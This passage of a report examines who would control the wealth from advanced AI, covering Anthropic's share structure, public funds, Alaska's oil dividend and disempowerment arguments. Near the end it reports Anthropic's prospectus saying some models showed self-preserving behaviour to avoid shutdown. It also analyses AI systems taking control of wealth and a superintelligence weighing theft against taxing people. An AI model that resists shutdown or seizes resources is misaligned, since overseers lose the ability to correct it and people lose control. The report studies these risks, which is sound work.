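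KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic justifies this by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The mission is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and investors who wanted quick profits might vote against it. In September 2026, for example, Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly, according to Observer. Shareholders might well have rejected that policy if they could have. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down much unless the rest of the industry does, so investors don't yet know how much profit the founders would give up.

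The founders' votes would let them forgo profits for the sake of safety, and also decide what happens to the profits Anthropic does make. The company doesn't plan to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). Growing companies often pay none, and their shareholders can still make money by selling their shares. But buyers will pay a high price only if they expect Anthropic to pay out a lot of cash eventually, and ordinary shareholders can't replace the directors who will decide whether it does.

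Shareholders do have some protection, because the founders also own Class A shares and can't pay themselves a dividend without paying everyone else. That protection weakens as the founders give their shares away. The seven founders would get roughly $10 billion of a $100 billion dividend now, but roughly $2 billion after giving away 80% of their shares. They might then care much more about how Anthropic spent the $100 billion than about receiving $2 billion of it.

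A public fund would face the same difficulty. If the United States government owned half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have just under 25% of the votes, and four founders could still outvote it. Anthropic has put about 5% of the company, worth $107 billion on 4 December, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those are Class N shares, so the fund's beneficiaries have no say in running the company.

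Investors don't seem to mind companies having more than one class of share. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had this structure. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But an investor who dislikes how a founder runs an ordinary company can sell the shares and buy something else. If one company took a tenth of world output, people who depended on its profits would have no comparable alternative.

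Control of an AI company is harder to get than ownership of it, at least in Anthropic's case. Anybody can buy shares that carry a claim on the company's profits, but the founders' controlling share isn't for sale. A government could change that with a law requiring the company to give a public fund voting shares or board seats, though shareholders would then have to trust the government instead of the founders.

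### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company also has to regulate it, and strict rules would cost it money. Suppose the public owned a $7 trillion fund, the size that Sanders's office expects from his bill, and a safety rule that delayed new models made AI shares fall by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, every American would get about $100 less a year, which would give even voters who had never thought about AI safety a reason to oppose the rule.

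The government already has an interest in AI profits because it taxes them, and a 5% stake would add only a little to that. But owning shares in particular companies also creates a temptation to favor them. A tax on profits brings in the same amount whichever company earns them, while a government that held shares in OpenAI would gain from rules that kept OpenAI's competitors out.

Governments may regulate AI companies lightly even if they own no shares in them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a scenario in which governments that badly want growth, and fear that a foreign rival will get ahead, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. That gives the companies an advantage in buying other businesses, and they absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. The largest become partners of the security services, and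 can then punish a country or firm they dislike by cutting off AI services it can't do without.

Carvalho describes this as a remote but catastrophic possibility in which the companies make the threats. If a government controlled such a company, ministers could make the same threats against newspapers or opposition parties. Public ownership would make that easier, although a government can also put pressure on companies it doesn't own.

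Countries have found ways to reduce the conflict. Since 1972 Norway has kept its oil policy, its oil regulator and its state oil company in separate organisations, and its wealth fund invests only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. When the American government took its stake in Intel, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This kind of arrangement makes it harder for politicians to misuse the shares, but the government gives up most of the control that ownership was supposed to bring.

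### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the best test of whether citizens can make a government keep paying them. In 1976, shortly before oil began flowing from the north of the state, voters amended the constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which must receive at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals. The state invests that money, and the legislature can spend only the earnings.

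Alaska began paying residents a yearly dividend out of those earnings in 1982. The first plan would have paid longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, and everyone who qualified got the same amount. The dividend later followed a formula in state law that gave residents about half of the fund's average earnings over the previous five years.

| Year | Dividend | |
|---|---|---|
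| 1982 | $1,000 | The first payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | The last year the state followed the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After the governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices; includes a one-off payment for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |

Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and Alaska, which had no income tax or state sales tax, soon had a huge budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money the legislature had set aside for dividends. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full amount.

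The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* in August 2017. It held that the legislature has to vote for the dividend each year, like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the court decided that the exception did not cover the dividend, so a formula in ordinary law could not guarantee its payment.

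In 2018 Alaska's legislature began taking about 5% of the Permanent Fund's value each year to pay for public services as well as dividends. Each dollar paid to residents now leaves a dollar less for schools and police. The dividend formula is still law, and in 2025 it would have given each resident well over $3,000. They got $1,000, which bought less than a third of what the first dividend bought in 1982.

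In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. The fund has survived because the constitution protects it, and it holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident. No politician has dared to abolish the dividend, which the state has paid every year since 1982. Residents have therefore kept ownership of the fund for half a century but lost control of more than half of its income.

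Under Sanders's bill Congress would also decide each year how to spend the fund's money, so Americans should expect something similar the first time a recession causes a budget shortfall. A constitutional right to the payment would be much safer, but amending the US Constitution is very hard. Giving people their own shares would also help, because shares are property and the government has to compensate people if it takes them. Social Security pensions don't have this protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to them, so Congress can change them.

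Alaska's politicians also faced voters who had jobs, ran businesses and could move to another state. A government whose population had no work might find it easier to cut the payments.

### When nobody needs the workers

Many historians and economists think that ordinary people won the vote and the welfare state partly because elites needed them. In Trammell and Ho's summary, factories brought workers together in cities and industry needed workers who could read, which made it easier for workers to organise a strike if the government refused them political rights. Employers also gained from having healthy, educated staff. If machines did all the work, none of this would hold, and a strike would have no effect.

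Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) develop the point in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. (Laine is also L Rudolf L, whose argument about a frozen society appeared earlier.) They compare AI to oil. Many oil-rich countries have poor schools and corrupt governments, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to make them productive. The two expect companies and governments that get their income from AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way. Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful, and spread control of AI widely, than rely on payments from whoever ends up with the money.

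The American federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's pay, so it currently has a strong interest in what they earn. Taxing AI systems instead, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend doing eventually, would protect the budget but make taxpayers less important to the government.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without anybody trying to take it from them. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to write books and spread ideas. At each step it may be sensible to let AI do a bit more, because a company or country that refuses will fall behind. The changes also reinforce one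 another. For example, companies that no longer need staff can spend their money on lobbying for looser rules, which let them replace more staff.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders to shoot at a crowd, and governments have fallen because soldiers refused. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about that, and this check on power would not return however shares were distributed.

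Carvalho thinks the political effects would be drastic. He argues that the rich have put up with reforms such as public education because owners of capital have, until now, always depended on workers. European countries built their welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions. If elites no longer needed or feared workers, they would have no reason to keep paying for schools or to support a basic income. He gives the example of the samurai, skilled swordsmen who lost their position in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could beat them.

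Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already pays large sums to people whose work has little market value, including the disabled, the very poor and above all the elderly, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing. In their account, taxpayers in effect enforce the system on one another. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each goes along partly because the courts would do the same to anyone else who cheated.

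Retired, disabled and very poor people receive support without having to be productive, but this is weaker evidence about a world where nearly everybody needs support. Retired people worked for decades, they vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. Disabled and very poor people have fewer of these advantages, and many countries treat them much less generously. Taxpayers are a large part of the population today, so they can outnumber and outvote those who cheat on their taxes. If a few hundred families owned most of the machines, support would depend on those families making one another pay.

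Trammell and Ho point out that, by the same logic, the rich could support everyone else indefinitely without any law, provided that each robot-owner cooperated only with other owners who made their yearly donation. But a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho don't know of anyone who wants to rely on it.

An outcome in between might look like Qatar, whose government gets most of its revenue from gas and gives citizens free health care and education without taxing their incomes. Citizens have almost no say in who governs them, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population get far fewer benefits. Where money is plentiful, such benefits can evidently last for decades without democracy, but the rulers decide who counts as a citizen and how much each citizen gets. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it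 remained one.

Ownership schemes can help with this problem if they start early. It is harder to take shares from people who already hold them, and whose neighbours and relatives do as well, than to deny shares to people who are still waiting for a law to be passed. Shares would also give people money for lawyers and campaigns. But owning shares wouldn't make people's work necessary to the economy again, so it would protect them only as long as courts and elections still worked.

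### Switching off the machines

Trammell and Ho illustrate how far control could go by suggesting a kill switch on some of the capital that citizens own. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment or buildings, and a device that could direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. People could then switch off machines as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. A government that stopped the payments, or a company that refused to share its profits, would lose part of its production.

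They admit that the idea can sound cartoonish and would be extremely dangerous if done badly. Their main aim is to show what it would mean for people to have real control over capital rather than a legal claim on it.

Much would depend on how many people had to agree to use a switch. Suppose a million citizens each owned part of the electricity grid and could shut it down alone. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the switch or having it stolen, there would be about 1,000 shutdowns a year. A single owner could also blackmail everybody else. Requiring half of the owners to agree would prevent this, but they would have to organise half a million people, as a trade union does, while the other side tried to divide them.

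Switches would also have to cover something that companies couldn't replace. If citizens could switch off 5% of the world's data centres, a company could rent computing elsewhere. If they could switch off a component that production depended on, the threat would be much stronger, because of the bottlenecks described earlier. Companies would then have a strong incentive to find a substitute. Until they did, a foreign government or a terrorist who got control of the switches could do enormous damage.

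Trammell and Ho say that a government could probably install such devices more cheaply, or at least more quickly, than millions of small shareholders could by asking for them. But it would have to be willing to give citizens the power to shut down the economy, and a government willing to do that would already be unusually trustworthy. The case for acting early is stronger for these switches than for any other scheme, because nobody could install them against the wishes of people who already controlled the machines.

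### Why the landowners lost

The report so far has assumed that AI does what its owners want, but there is some evidence that it may not. According to International Business Times, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that some had shown self-preserving behaviour to avoid being shut down. The company also said that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure against.

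The weaker form of the worry is that AI systems might gradually end up with most of the wealth without anyone breaking the law. Europe's landowning aristocrats are a precedent. Before the industrial revolution, they owned most of the continent's capital and controlled its politics. Industry needed a lot of capital, so they should have been in the best position to own the new economy. Within two centuries they had become minor or irrelevant, in many countries without any political revolution.

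They lost out for several reasons, and each might apply to people who own shares today:

- The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways, and the old owners were slow to move.
- Nobody could buy a slice of the whole economy. Much of the growth came from new firms, and many of these started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their own profits, so they never needed the aristocrats' money.
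- Landlords knew how much wheat a field would yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. They didn't know how much a mill would earn on the same field, so the mill owner kept most of the gain.
- Investors knew much less about a business than the people running it.

If existing owners lose some of their share to newcomers each time the economy turns over, the losses compound. If they start with everything and keep 99% of their share each time, they have 90% of the total after ten turnovers and 61% after fifty. If they keep 90% each time, they have 35% after ten and half a per cent after fifty. Faster growth shortens the time between turnovers. An economy that grows 3% a year takes 78 years to become ten times as large, while one that grows 30% a year takes less than nine.

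This argument can be reconciled with the one that old fortunes would last forever once machines did all the work, because the two differ about who the newcomers are. If AI systems remain property, whatever they earn goes to their owners, and people as a group lose nothing. If AI systems can hold money, sign contracts and start companies for themselves, they take the place of the mill owners. The law doesn't allow that now, but an AI that managed a business much better than its owners understood it might control the money in practice, whatever the law said. Ordinary shareholders already have little influence over Anthropic's human founders, and they would know even less about what a superintelligent manager was doing than they know about what the founders do.

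People could lose most of the wealth to AI systems without becoming poor. The aristocrats' descendants live far more comfortably than their ancestors did, and people with savings would probably become much richer even as their share of the economy fell. But people would no longer decide what the economy was for. Adding more shareholders can't prevent this. Governments would have to ban AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs independently of any person, and be able to enforce the ban.

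### A superintelligence with reasons to hold back

In the worse case, an AI takes what it wants. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) that even this need not be a catastrophe. He models a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it.

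At first Thompson assumes that people can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity and computing power or cutting off its internet access. They will do so whenever the punishment costs them less than the theft. An AI that expects to be punished will buy the zinc. Like human thieves, it will still get away with thefts too small to be worth stopping.

Next he supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can then move their production to the territory of another AI that steals less. To keep them, the first AI takes only part of what they make. This works only if people can move and the AIs don't agree to be equally greedy.

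Then Thompson takes away the rivals as well. A single AI that rules everybody has an interest in people's output, because it can take some of it every year. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about dictators, who do better by taxing their subjects than by robbing them once. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s what it can take in each later year from people who have lost their reason to work, and T what it gets each year from a moderate tax. If δ is the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain today, it prefers the tax when

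δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose a government could either steal 100 now and 10 in every later year, or tax people 30 a year forever, starting now. The tax is worth more to the government if δ, the value it places today on receiving 1 next year, is above 70/90, or about 0.78.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its life lies ahead. But its patience also depends on what it could do with the stolen goods. If it could invest them at a return of 8%, a gain next year would be worth δ = 1/1.08, or 0.93, of the same gain today, and in this example it would choose the tax. At 30%, δ would be 0.77 and it would steal everything. So the explosive growth that optimists hope for would make an AI more tempted to steal. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it would also be impatient.

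In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson argues that people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, leaving nothing worth stealing, until the AI paid them in advance. The AI would pay if it were patient enough. But the model lets the AI only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. An AI strong enough to take everything could presumably also threaten people until they went back to work. Thompson treats enslavement separately, and says that a patient owner would at least have reason to keep its slaves healthy and educated.

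On his account, the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient. These conditions may occur together, because an AI strong enough to ignore every government is also more likely to have no rivals.

The model's biggest assumption is that people produce something the AI wants and can't get with fewer resources without them. If the AI could run the zinc mines with robots and get 40 a year after the theft instead of 10, taking everything would beat a tax of 30 a year, however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that its computing power would have better uses, such as designing new machines, so it would gain more by leaving the mining to people. Similarly, in Restrepo's model people's work is worth the computing power it saves. But people also use land, energy and food. If those were worth more to the AI than the work, it would gain by getting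 rid of the people.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, as a factory harms its neighbours with smoke. He suggests that people could pay it to be more careful. They would need to have something it wanted and could not take.

In all of Thompson's cases after the first, people are safe because they can leave, will produce more next year, or can refuse to produce, not because they have property rights. A share in an AI company provides none of these protections, and the last two would be worthless if a superintelligence did all the work. Spreading the shares more widely would help only while people could still punish an AI that broke the rules.
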